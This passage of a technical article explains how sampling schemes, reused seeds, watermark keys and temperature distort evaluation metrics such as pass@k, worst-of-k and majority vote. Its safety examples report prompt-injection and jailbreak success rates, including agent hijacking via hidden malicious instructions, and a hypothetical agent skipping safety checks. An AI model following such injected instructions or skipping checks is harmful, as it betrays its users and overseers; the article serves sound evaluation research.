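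The choice of puzzles probably explains much of this success. In a Sudoku with one solution, the model writes out the correct grid directly. If only one text is correct, the correct responses fill a single interval, and a lattice reaches the ceiling exactly. Li and colleagues chose tasks with compact symbolic answers to avoid cases where many texts mean the same thing. When the model writes a long chain of reasoning, the correct responses are probably scattered along the line, so a lattice may do little better than independent sampling, or occasionally worse.

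The ceiling also helps check whether a method is exact. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) studies a diffusion language model, which refines all the tokens of a response together instead of writing them in order. The method changes the model's logits to push each response away from earlier ones in the batch. At temperature 0, the unmodified model gives the same response every time, so each problem has a success probability of 0 or 1 and the ceiling on pass@16 equals pass@1, which is 19.5% on HumanEval. The new method reached 41.5%, which is impossible for an exact sampler, so its responses no longer come from the original policy. It may well still be a good way to solve programming problems.

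### Success within k attempts

Safety tests often ask whether an attack succeeds at least once in k attempts. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks by hiding malicious instructions in data it would read. The tests used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Newer models resist such attacks better. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

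An attacker who repeats the same request normally gets fresh random numbers each time, as do ten separate users, so the relevant quantity is the independent pass@k. If an attack succeeds within ten independent attempts only 65% of the time, a lattice could give a pass@10 of 1, or of 0.10 if the successes happen to lie in an unlucky pattern. The lattice's own pass@k is the right quantity if the developer will deploy a lattice sampler, for example to generate several programs and keep one that passes its tests. Neither quantity measures the success of an attacker who rewrites the attack after each failure.

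An evaluator who already has lattice responses might try to reweight them to match independent sampling. Li and colleagues considered this for pairs of responses in a training algorithm. They derived the probability that a lattice produces any given pair, which would be the denominator of the importance weight. But reweighting can't reproduce independent sampling, because some pairs that independent sampling can produce never occur in a lattice. For example, independent sampling can return the same unlikely response twice, but a lattice can't if its points are too far apart for two of them to land in that response's short interval. Correct weights would have averaged 1, but in practice the average was substantially lower.

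Drawing several independent lattices solves the problem. If the evaluator takes one response from each of k lattices with independent shifts, those k responses are independent exact draws. Averaging over every way of picking them gives

1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₖ),

where m₁ to mₖ are the success rates in the k lattices. This is an unbiased estimate of the independent pass@k. For example, if two lattices have success rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Pass@10 requires at least ten lattices per prompt, but each can be as small as two responses. The same lattices also provide a standard error for the measured rate.

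### Estimating the single-response rate first

With independent attempts, pass@k depends only on p. It's therefore tempting to measure the success rate p̂ on a prompt, which any exact sampler can do without bias, and report 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. This estimate is usually too low. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it lowers it. The bias is approximately

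−½ k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2) × Var(p̂).

The 10% task has an independent pass@10 of 0.651, but this method gives an average of 0.494 with ten independent responses and 0.634 with 100. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

Spreading out the responses can reduce this bias because it reduces the variance of p̂. If the solutions fill a single interval of length 0.1, ten lattice responses always give p̂ = 0.1, and the formula returns exactly 0.651. But in the last arrangement in the table, p̂ is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives an average of 0.10. The accuracy of the plug-in method therefore depends on the accuracy of p̂, which can't be determined from a single lattice.

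Pass@k must be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that using the average success rate for a whole benchmark can overstate pass@k. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 10%, which would give a pass@10 of 0.651. The correct value is 0.446, because extra attempts don't help on the problems it can't solve.

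Attack success rates show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attack had a 4.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The difference suggests that some attacks almost never work, even after many attempts.

The standard estimator is undefined when there are fewer than k responses per prompt, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) notes. One alternative is to fit a distribution to the success rates across prompts and average 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that uses a scaled beta distribution. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* fits a beta-binomial distribution to the number of successes in ten responses per prompt, which assumes binomial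 noise in each count. Lattice counts often vary less than binomial counts, in which case the fit would make the prompts look more alike than they are and overstate pass@k.

### Best-of-k

*Best-of-k* generates k responses, picks one with a selection rule and scores only that one. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the best-of-k score with a perfect selector, one that uses the unit tests. A realistic selector does worse. They generated 100 programs per problem with a further-trained version of Codex and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The chosen program was correct for 44.5% of problems, compared with 77.5% for the perfect selector and 37.7% for a single response.

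Spreading out the responses can help or hurt, depending on the selector. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are wrong but get the selector's highest rating. Best-of-10 picks one of these wrong responses 65% of the time if the ten responses are independent, and every time if they come from a lattice that always includes one.

With independent responses, a rule similar to the pass@k formula gives an unbiased estimate. The rule ranks the n responses from lowest to highest selector rating, assuming no ties. The response at rank j has the highest rating in a random set of k with probability C(j − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k). For five responses and k = 2, these probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimate is the average of the responses' scores, weighted by these probabilities.

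This formula fails for a single lattice for the same reason as the pass@k formula. The success rate alone isn't enough to correct it, because the result also depends on how the selector rates successes and failures. But the evaluator can recover the independent score by taking one response from each of k independent lattices and applying the selector to them. This works even if the selector compares the responses with one another.

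### Worst-of-k

*Worst-of-k* is the lowest score among k responses. For yes/no scores, it measures how often all k succeed, which matters if users need a system to work every time. If responses are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k. When c of n responses succeed, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* gives the unbiased estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k). If four of five responses succeed and k is 2, the estimate is 6/10 = 0.6. Plugging the measured success rate into p^k gives 0.8² = 0.64, but this method is biased upwards.

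Suppose a model responds safely 90% of the time. Ten independent responses are all safe with probability 0.349, and ten identical responses are all safe with probability 0.90. If ten responses sampled with a lattice always include exactly one unsafe response, the probability is zero. Spreading out the responses therefore makes the model look less reliable, although each response is still safe with probability 0.90.

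An evaluator can recover the independent value by multiplying the success rates of k independent lattices. For graded scores, the worst of k independent responses reaches a given grade with probability P^k, where P is the probability that one response reaches it. This depends only on the distribution of single-response grades, which exact samples estimate without bias at every grade. Raising those estimates to the power k still introduces an upward bias, so a safety test that does this will tend to overstate a model's reliability.

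### Majority vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting, under the name self-consistency, for questions where different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

Spreading out the responses tends to make the model's most likely answer win a majority vote more often, whether or not it is correct. Suppose there are two possible answers, each filling a single interval, and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The majority of three independent responses is correct 64.8% of the time. With three lattice responses, two are correct 80% of the time and one is correct the other 20%, so majority-vote accuracy rises to 80%. But if the model is correct only 40% of the time, the lattice lowers majority-vote accuracy from 35.2% to 20%.

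A benchmark's overall score can therefore go up or down. The gains Amballa and colleagues found with 40 responses also don't hold for every number of responses. On CommonsenseQA with Gemma 7B, lattice sampling did worse than independent sampling with few responses and overtook it only with more than five.

Estimating the score of a vote among independent responses requires the probability of every final answer, not just the single-response success rate. If a model is correct 40% of the time, the correct answer will usually win a vote among many responses when the wrong answers are split evenly among six alternatives, but lose when they are all the same. Simulating independent votes from the measured answer frequencies gives an approximate score, and its bias depends on how precise those frequencies are. Taking one response from each of k independent lattices again gives an unbiased estimate,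 but a vote among 40 responses then requires at least 40 lattices for each question.

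## When do reused seeds or watermark keys distort a measurement?

An exact sampler samples from the policy's distribution only on average over its random numbers. Fixing the seed makes an exponential race deterministic. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a seed that produces the exponential numbers 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 always returns token 2. A randomly chosen seed, however, returns token 2 with probability 0.3. The precision of a measured rate therefore depends on how many different seeds the evaluator uses and which responses share them.

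### One prompt under one seed

Evaluation scripts often set a seed so that others can reproduce the results. Suppose a script sends one prompt 100 times, with seed 42 on every request. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, notes that vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gives each seeded request its own random number generator. All 100 requests therefore use the same random numbers and, apart from small hardware effects, return the same response.

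The *effective sample size* is the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate. By the earlier variance formula, k responses with an average correlation of ρ have an effective sample size of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If all k responses are identical, ρ is 1 and the effective sample size is 1, however large k is. A second run with seed 42 gives the same figure as the first because it repeats the same draw, so the match can be mistaken for a successful replication.

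Reusing a seed can also bias the rate when testing agents. An agent sends the model a new request at each step of a task, and if every request carries the same seed, every step starts from the same random numbers. Suppose an agent decides at two steps whether to run a safety check, the first token of its reply determines its choice, and it has a 10% probability of skipping the check at each step. It skips both checks 1% of the time with fresh noise at each step, but 10% of the time when both steps use the same noise. Averaging over many seeds doesn't correct this bias, just as it doesn't when noise is reused from one token to the next.

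### One seed for every question

A script can also use a new seed for each pass through a benchmark but the same seed for every question within that pass. Each question then gets fresh noise in every pass, so its measured rate is correct, but the answers within a pass depend on one another.

Ali tested this on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B made 100 passes through the questions at temperature 1, with a separate seed for every answer in one run and a single seed for all the answers in a pass in another. Ali measured how much the proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied between passes. For comparison, he shuffled each question's answers between passes, which removes any link between questions. The variance was 1.03 times its shuffled level with separate seeds and 11.8 times with shared seeds.

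This happens because the exponential race attaches each random number to a token. If the token "B" gets a small number at the step where the model writes its answer, "B" has an advantage on every question in the pass. The model then does better on questions whose correct answer is B and worse on the rest. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. The variance in the number of correct answers was 0.83 times what independent draws would produce, so an evaluator who looked only at total scores would not have noticed the effect.

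Ali's main test detects the problem without using the letters. It keeps the questions that the model answered correctly in between 5% and 95% of passes, and calculates the correlation between every pair of them across passes. The eigenvalues of this correlation matrix show how much groups of questions vary together. If the questions were independent, every true eigenvalue would be 1, but a limited number of passes spreads the measured values out. For N questions and K passes, noise alone should produce eigenvalues up to about

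(1 + √(N/K))².

The shared-seed run had 41 such questions and 100 passes, which gives a limit of 2.69. Four eigenvalues exceeded that limit, the largest at 10.00. No eigenvalue exceeded the limit in any of the twelve runs with separate seeds. The letter of the correct answer explained 73% of the variance in how strongly each question belonged to the largest group. However, the test can miss small groups. In simulations where only nine questions were linked, it detected the link at most a quarter of the time.

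The cancellation in Ali's total scores depended on the balanced answer letters, and a safety evaluation may have no similar balance. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts 10% of the time, and its first token is either "Sorry" or "Sure". If all the prompts share one seed, the model refuses all of them or none, so the standard error from a single pass is 30 percentage points, compared with 3 for separate seeds. The problem remains when refusal rates differ between prompts. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of refusals in a pass with one seed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Its standard error is 29 points, compared with 4 for separate seeds.

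Other features shared by the questions in a pass can have the same effect. When Ali put the same five worked examples before every question in a pass, Llama 3 8B tended to copy their answer letters. This time the effect did not cancel, and the variance in the number of correct answers rose to 1.51 times the independent level.

### Noise that developers share on purpose

The same dependence can be useful in a product, because users may want a model to answer similar questions in a similar way. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) reuse Gumbel noise across prompts for this purpose in *Waste Not, Want Not*. In the simpler version of their method, each position in a response has its own noise, which is the same for every prompt. This works less well when two similar answers put the same word at different positions.

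Their second version therefore recycles noise from one token to the next. Simply reusing it would give the wrong distribution, as in the earlier example where a model could write only AA or BB. The correction is easiest to see with exponential numbers. If a race ends at time W, every losing token j still has part of its exponential number left, namely

Eⱼ − pⱼW.

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so this remainder has the same distribution as a fresh exponential number, whichever token won. In the running example, token 2 wins at time 1.0. Token 1 keeps 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, token 3 keeps 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and only token 2 gets a new number. The next token then has exactly the right probability, but a token with a small remainder still has an advantage. To keep different responses synchronized, the software also stores the replacement numbers and uses the same ones for every prompt.

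De Mijolla and colleagues generated answers to 300 questions and to reworded versions of them. Recycled noise raised the average similarity between paired answers from 72.0 to 80.9 for Mistral 7B, on a scale where identical answers score 100. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose answers were already similar, the average rose from 85.6 to 87.4.

Another of their experiments shows how much this sharing could distort an evaluation. Mistral 7B answered 20 programming questions, and the researchers checked whether each answer began directly with code. Under independent sampling, the answers to two different questions matched in this respect 50% of the time. With the same recycled noise, they matched 73% of the time. If a share s of answers begin with code under one particular set of noise, two answers match with probability

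s² + (1 − s)² = ½ + 2(s − ½)².

For this to average 0.73, s must typically differ from one half by √(0.23/2), or 34 percentage points. Estimating the share from a single set of noise would therefore give a standard error of about 34 points, and more questions of the same kind would not reduce it below that. De Mijolla and colleagues also acknowledge that identical prompts always get identical responses, so repeating a prompt adds no information.

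### Watermarks use a key in place of a seed

A provider may watermark its model's text so it can later test whether a passage came from the model. A *distortion-free watermark* replaces the sampler's random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key. Anyone with the key can recalculate these numbers and check whether those for a passage's tokens were unusually favourable.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, describe three ways to choose the numbers for each token. Two responses to the same prompt can share noise under all three:

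| Method | What determines a token's noise | When two responses share noise |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram | The secret key and the previous n tokens | Wherever their previous n tokens match, including at the start |
| Position | The secret key and the token's position | At every position |
| Fixed list | The next entry in a secret list, from a random starting point | At every position if they have the same starting point |

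Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection. The first gives each token the right probability on average over keys. The second does the same for each whole response, which makes the watermark an exact sampler. The third gives several responses the same joint distribution as independent ones.

The first level doesn't guarantee the second. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) explains that an n-gram watermark chooses the same token again if the same context recurs within a response, and that deployed watermarks avoid this by switching off at repeated contexts.

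Even the second level holds only on average over keys. The formal definition in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) requires the right distribution for a randomly chosen key, but not for each key. *SimpleMark* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin with two keys, one of which always gives heads and the other tails. If a provider keeps one key permanently, the evaluator can't average over the others. The resulting error is variance over the choice of key, but in practice it behaves like a bias because repeating the test doesn't reduce it.

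An n-gram watermark partly averages this error out because different contexts produce different noise, but this works less well for the first few tokens. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied the watermark in vLLM, which by default uses the previous four tokens of the response as context and ignores the prompt. The first token of every response therefore has the same empty context. If a benchmark asks for a single letter, every question gets the same noise, as in Ali's shared-seed run, and another pass over the benchmark doesn't change it.

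### Why one key can't give independent responses

Wu and colleagues prove that no watermark can reach the third level if keys collide, meaning that the same key and context supply the noise more than once. The case of two responses of one token each shows why. Let F(t) be the probability of token t under a particular key. Its average over keys must be p(t), the model's own probability. If both responses use the same key, the probability that both are t, averaged over keys, is E[F(t)²]. This must equal p(t)² for the responses to be independent. The average of a square equals the square of the average only if F(t) never varies, so every key must give the model's own distribution, which leaves no watermark to detect.

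Using a different key for every response would avoid collisions, but the detector would have to test every key, which would produce more false positives. If each key wrongly flags 1% of human texts, testing 100 independent keys would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Wu and colleagues conclude that collisions are inevitable under existing schemes, but accept that a new way of choosing keys might avoid them.

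They measure the distortion under a fixed key by the total variation distance from the model's distribution. For the race and for inverse-CDF sampling, its average over keys is

1 − Σ p(t)².

In the running example, this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. With independent keys, two responses have the same token with probability Σ p(t)², which is 0.46 here. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) proves that this holds for every distortion-free scheme. Ordinary independent sampling gives the same probability, so the dependence comes from reusing keys, not from watermarking itself.

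Wu and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 prompts with 100 responses to each, comparing the average scores of watermarked and unwatermarked responses for every prompt. In translation, the typical gap was 5.64 BLEU points for the Gumbel watermark and 5.54 for inverse-CDF sampling, compared with 0.77 between two sets of unwatermarked responses.

These figures are close to what identical responses would produce. If one response has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent averages of 100 responses has standard deviation √(2/100)σ, or 0.14σ. If the 100 responses in one average were identical, that average would equal a single response, and the difference would have standard deviation 1.005σ, which is 7.1 times as large. The measured ratio for the Gumbel watermark is 5.64/0.77, or 7.3, so the 100 watermarked responses to a prompt apparently provided about as much information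 as one response.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, the *beta-watermark*, uses the key only to shift some probability between tokens, then samples with true randomness. This reduced the translation gap to between 0.86 and 1.24 points, depending on the watermark's strength. But the weakest version was much harder to detect. At a 1% false positive rate, it was detected in 41% of texts, compared with 95% for the strongest version.

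### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Guo and colleagues show that collisions also occur long after the start of a response. Suppose ten responses reason differently but all write "The answer is" before answering. If these words fill the watermark's context, the watermark uses the same noise to sample all ten answers. A fixed format such as JSON has the same effect.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered each question ten times. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, all ten short answers were identical for 99.9% of questions with vLLM's default watermark, compared with 36% without it. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 57.1% to 54.7%, since a vote among identical answers is no better than a single answer. The size of the majority normally helps predict whether the answer is correct, but with the watermark it predicted this no better than chance. The effect was smaller on GSM8K, where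 the model writes out its reasoning and all ten responses were identical for 8% of questions.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) switches between two keys to try to restore variety. Guo and colleagues calculate how much dependence remains. If each response uses the second key with probability λ, two responses use the same key with probability λ² + (1 − λ)². With vLLM's default of λ = 0.1, that probability is 0.82. When the contexts always match, ten answers then have an effective sample size of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.82), or about 1.2. The best setting, λ = 0.5, raises it only to 1.8.

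Two other fixes make the responses in a request fully independent. One gives each response its own key from a small pool. The other records the contexts that the responses have used and samples with ordinary randomness whenever one recurs. Guo and colleagues credit this second method to Hu and colleagues. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to it because the proof assumes collisions, which this method prevents.

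Both repairs make the watermark harder to detect. On GSM8K answers in JSON format, the watermark was detected in 51.6% of responses with a single fixed key, 33.1% with a pool of ten keys and 28.6% with the record of contexts. Guo and colleagues' method, SOLO, adds tokens from further back to each context, so that different responses share fewer contexts. With SOLO, the detection rate was 37.1% and the responses remained independent.

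This independence holds only among responses to a single request. Separate requests still share the provider's key, so sending the same prompt ten times can bring the collisions back. Different questions can also share noise at the start of their responses.

### What the Gemini field test can show

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed and tested on real users. The software draws many candidate tokens from the model and pairs them off in a knockout tournament, in which numbers calculated from the key decide the winners. The candidates are drawn at random, so the key doesn't fully determine which token is chosen.

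Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up share of ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down share was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference.

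This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make Gemini's responses noticeably worse overall. Each rating concerns one response, and the ratings cover many kinds of prompts and contexts. But an average over many prompts can't show that the rate on any particular prompt is right. The watermark could raise the rate on some prompts and lower it on others, as the shared seed did for different answer letters in Ali's experiment.

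User ratings are also too coarse to detect changes in rare behaviour. Suppose the watermark doubled the frequency of some dangerous response from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Ten million watermarked responses would then include about 100 extra cases, or 0.001%. Even if all of them received a thumbs-down, the change in ratings would be much smaller than the differences that Google found insignificant.

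The ratings also don't measure the effect on scores that combine several responses. Dathathri and colleagues chose a version of SynthID-Text that protects one response at a time, and they acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety between responses. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the models reasoned before answering TriviaQA questions, all ten responses were identical 27% of the time with SynthID-Text, compared with 0.5% with SOLO. SynthID-Text also lowered majority-vote accuracy on TriviaQA by 3.7 percentage points and pass@10 across all tasks by 4.4 points.

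Evaluators may also encounter the SynthID-Text watermark outside Gemini, because Google has released it as open source and the Hugging Face Transformers library includes a version of it.

### What should go into the seed

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by calculating a separate seed for each response from a few labels. The right labels depend on the measurement:

| Measurement | Model | Test question | Repeat number |
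|---|---|---|---|
| One model's average rate, pass@k or majority vote | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between two models' average scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Win-rate as users would experience it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of a change in the prompt's wording | No | Yes, but not its wording | Yes |
| Rate from evenly spaced responses | Optional | Yes | Number of the lattice, not the response |

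Leaving the model out of the seed gives both models the same noise, which usually makes the difference between them more precise. For the same reason, an evaluator who tests two wordings of a question should base the seed on the question's ID, because a seed calculated from the prompt text would give the two versions unrelated noise. All the responses in a lattice must share one random shift, so only a new lattice gets a new seed.

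For agents, the seed also needs to include the step number, so that each request within a task gets fresh noise. If the goal is to measure how much results vary between runs, the seed should also include a run number that changes with each run.

The software should combine the labels with a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random. Adding the labels would give many responses the same seed. For example, question 3 on repeat 5 would get the same seed as question 4 on repeat 4. With 500 questions and 100 repeats, addition produces only 599 different seeds for 50,000 responses.

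None of this helps if a watermark key, rather than the seed, supplies the noise. vLLM lets individual requests opt out of its watermark, and an evaluator who controls the request should do so. An evaluator using an outside provider can check for a fixed key by sending an open-ended prompt several times with different seeds at a normal temperature. If the responses keep starting with the same long run of words, a fixed key may be the cause, and counting them as independent would overstate the precision of the measured rate.

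## What do temperature, truncation and forced output formats change?

An exact sampler reproduces the distribution of one policy, and a policy includes its decoding settings. An evaluator who changes the temperature is therefore measuring a different policy, and no sampling scheme can make the two policies' rates agree. Averaging over seeds makes the measured rate more precise, but averaging over temperatures gives the rate for a mixture of policies that few users encounter.

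### The race at another temperature

At temperature T, the race uses pᵢ^(1/T) in place of pᵢ, so the token with the smallest arrival time, Eᵢ/pᵢ^(1/T), wins. The software doesn't need to rescale these weights to sum to 1, because that would multiply every arrival time by the same number and leave their order unchanged.

In the running example, with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and E = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5), token 2 wins at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The arrival times become 2.5, 3.3 and 50, so token 1 wins. Over many races, token 1 wins 78% of the time instead of 60%, and token 3 wins 2% instead of 10%.

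The Gumbel form shows how the winner depends on temperature when the noise stays the same. Token i's score is (log pᵢ)/T + Gᵢ. Multiplying every score by T doesn't change which is largest, so the winner has the largest value of

log pᵢ + T × Gᵢ.

Each token's score is now a straight line in T. At a temperature close to zero, the most probable token has the highest score. As T rises, a token can overtake the leader only if it has larger noise and a lower probability. With fixed noise, raising the temperature therefore either leaves the choice unchanged or moves it to a less probable token. In the example, token 2 overtakes token 1 at T = 0.63 and stays ahead.

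### How far a rate can move

When there are only two possible tokens, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model starts a harmful answer with probability 1% at T = 1, the odds are 1 to 99, and at T = 0.5 they fall to 1 to 9,801.

| Temperature | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9.1% |

On average, users at temperature 1 would see this behaviour once in 100 responses, while an evaluator testing at temperature 0.7 would see it about once in 700.

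Lowering the temperature can make a model less safe. Suppose a model has three tokens that begin a refusal, each with probability 20%, and one that begins a harmful answer, with probability 40%. It refuses 60% of the time at T = 1 and 68% at T = 2, but 43% at T = 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the refusal rate, because the most probable single token begins the harmful answer.

Greedy decoding, which software usually offers as temperature 0, is the limit of lowering the temperature. It gives one response per prompt, apart from small hardware effects, so the measured rate for each prompt is either 0 or 1. It therefore can't distinguish a prompt on which the model misbehaves 1% of the time from one on which it does so 40% of the time. A benchmark-wide greedy rate of 2% means that the model misbehaves in its greedy response to 2% of the prompts, not that it has a 2% chance of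 misbehaving on each prompt.

Larsen found that one greedy response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of five greedy runs 98.7% of the time, and he recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0. One such sample is enough to learn the greedy verdict, but it provides little information about how often the model complies at the temperature people use.

### What experiments found

Larsen's tests also separate the effect of the seed from the effect of temperature. For each temperature, the table shows the share of harmful prompts whose label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed between the five seeds.

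| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These figures depend on the number of seeds. If a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label on each run, the chance of seeing more than one label is 23% over five independent runs and 64% over 20. More label changes don't imply more harmful answers. The share of full answers was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent at that temperature rather than safer.

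Attack success rates show a less consistent pattern. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) notes that the papers introducing three well-known attacks set the target model's temperature to 0 for PAIR, 0.7 for AutoDAN and 1 for LAA. In its own tests, LAA's success rate against a model with no assigned persona rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. PAIR's success rates, at 0–18%, were too low to show a clear trend.

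*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and the paper concludes that the temperature needn't be reported. But the evaluation set had only ten prompts, which is too few to support that conclusion. One changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, so a real effect of that size could easily go unnoticed.

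The judge's temperature had a larger effect in the same experiments. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge, itself a language model, returned a verdict of "harmful" ten times in a row. The Crescendo attack had a success rate of 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the judge repeats its first verdict, so requiring ten verdicts is no stricter than requiring one.

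A weak grader can also count incoherent high-temperature text as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly sent unchanged harmful requests at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The apparent success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a Qwen3 model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper does not establish how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real harmful answers that a single response would have missed.

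*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on mathematics benchmarks and reports standard deviations in accuracy of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have 30 and 40 questions. If a model's answers to 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The largest figures therefore suggest that the answers within a run depended on one another, for example through a shared seed, or that the figures aren't standard deviations.

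Temperature 0 doesn't make long agent tasks repeatable either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each test ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Variation between runs never fell at temperature 0, and sometimes rose. For Qwen3-32B with one agent program, the paper reports variation of 0.7% at temperature 0.6 and 1.2% at temperature 0.

### Tempering tokens is not tempering responses

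A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each token and rescales, but it does not do the same to the probability of each whole response. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that it does a common misconception.

Suppose a model begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time and then refuses in one of six equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "Sure" and always gives the same answer. Each refusal then has probability 0.1, and the compliant response has probability 0.4.

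With token-level tempering at T = 0.5, "Sorry" has probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), so the refusal rate rises from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives the six refusals a total weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the compliant response a weight of 0.16, so the refusal rate falls to 27%. Greedy decoding always refuses here, although the compliant response is the most probable single response.

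The difference comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Token-level tempering gives response y the probability

π(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where Zₜ is the sum of the tempered probabilities at step t. Tempering whole responses divides by a single constant instead. The two agree only if the product of the Zₜ is the same for every response, but each Zₜ depends on the text so far. In the example, the second step has Z = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after "Sorry" and Z = 1 after "Sure". Dividing by 1/6 makes each refusal six times as probable relative to the compliant response as it would be under whole-response tempering.

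Tempering whole responses exactly requires accounting for what could follow each token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the correct next-token probability is the ordinary low-temperature probability multiplied by a factor for the expected likelihood of later text. Nothing follows the last token, so there tempering the whole response and tempering each token give the same probabilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that this factor favours tokens after which the model concentrates its probability on a few continuations. "Sure" is such a token in the example.

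The methods in these papers apply temperature to whole responses to improve a model's reasoning. Ordinary software applies it to each token, so an evaluator normally has to measure the token-level policy. The example also shows why the rate at one temperature doesn't determine the rate at another. The model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, but its refusal rate at T = 0.5 depends on how the probability is divided among tokens at every step.

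### Measuring several temperatures at once

To measure how temperature affects a rate, an evaluator can use the same exponential random numbers at every temperature, as when comparing two models. In the running example, the earlier match formula gives an 81% chance that T = 1 and T = 0.5 pick the same token, compared with 53% under independent noise. The benefit again fades once the texts diverge, and it disappears when one temperature is 0, because greedy decoding uses no random numbers.

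Sharing noise requires control over the seed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers it tested, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, offered no seed setting in their public interfaces. Even when a provider accepts a seed, infrastructure changes can alter the output.

Reweighting needs no new responses. Suppose the evaluator has responses drawn from π at temperature 1 and wants the rate under π′, the policy at another temperature. Each response gets the importance weight w(y) = π′(y)/π(y), and the estimate is the average of w(y)h(y), where h(y) is again 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

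Σ π(y) × π′(y)/π(y) × h(y) = Σ π′(y) h(y),

which is the rate under π′. This requires π to give some probability to every response with the behaviour that π′ can produce. The evaluator must also know each Zₜ, which depends on the whole vocabulary at that step. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens isn't enough.
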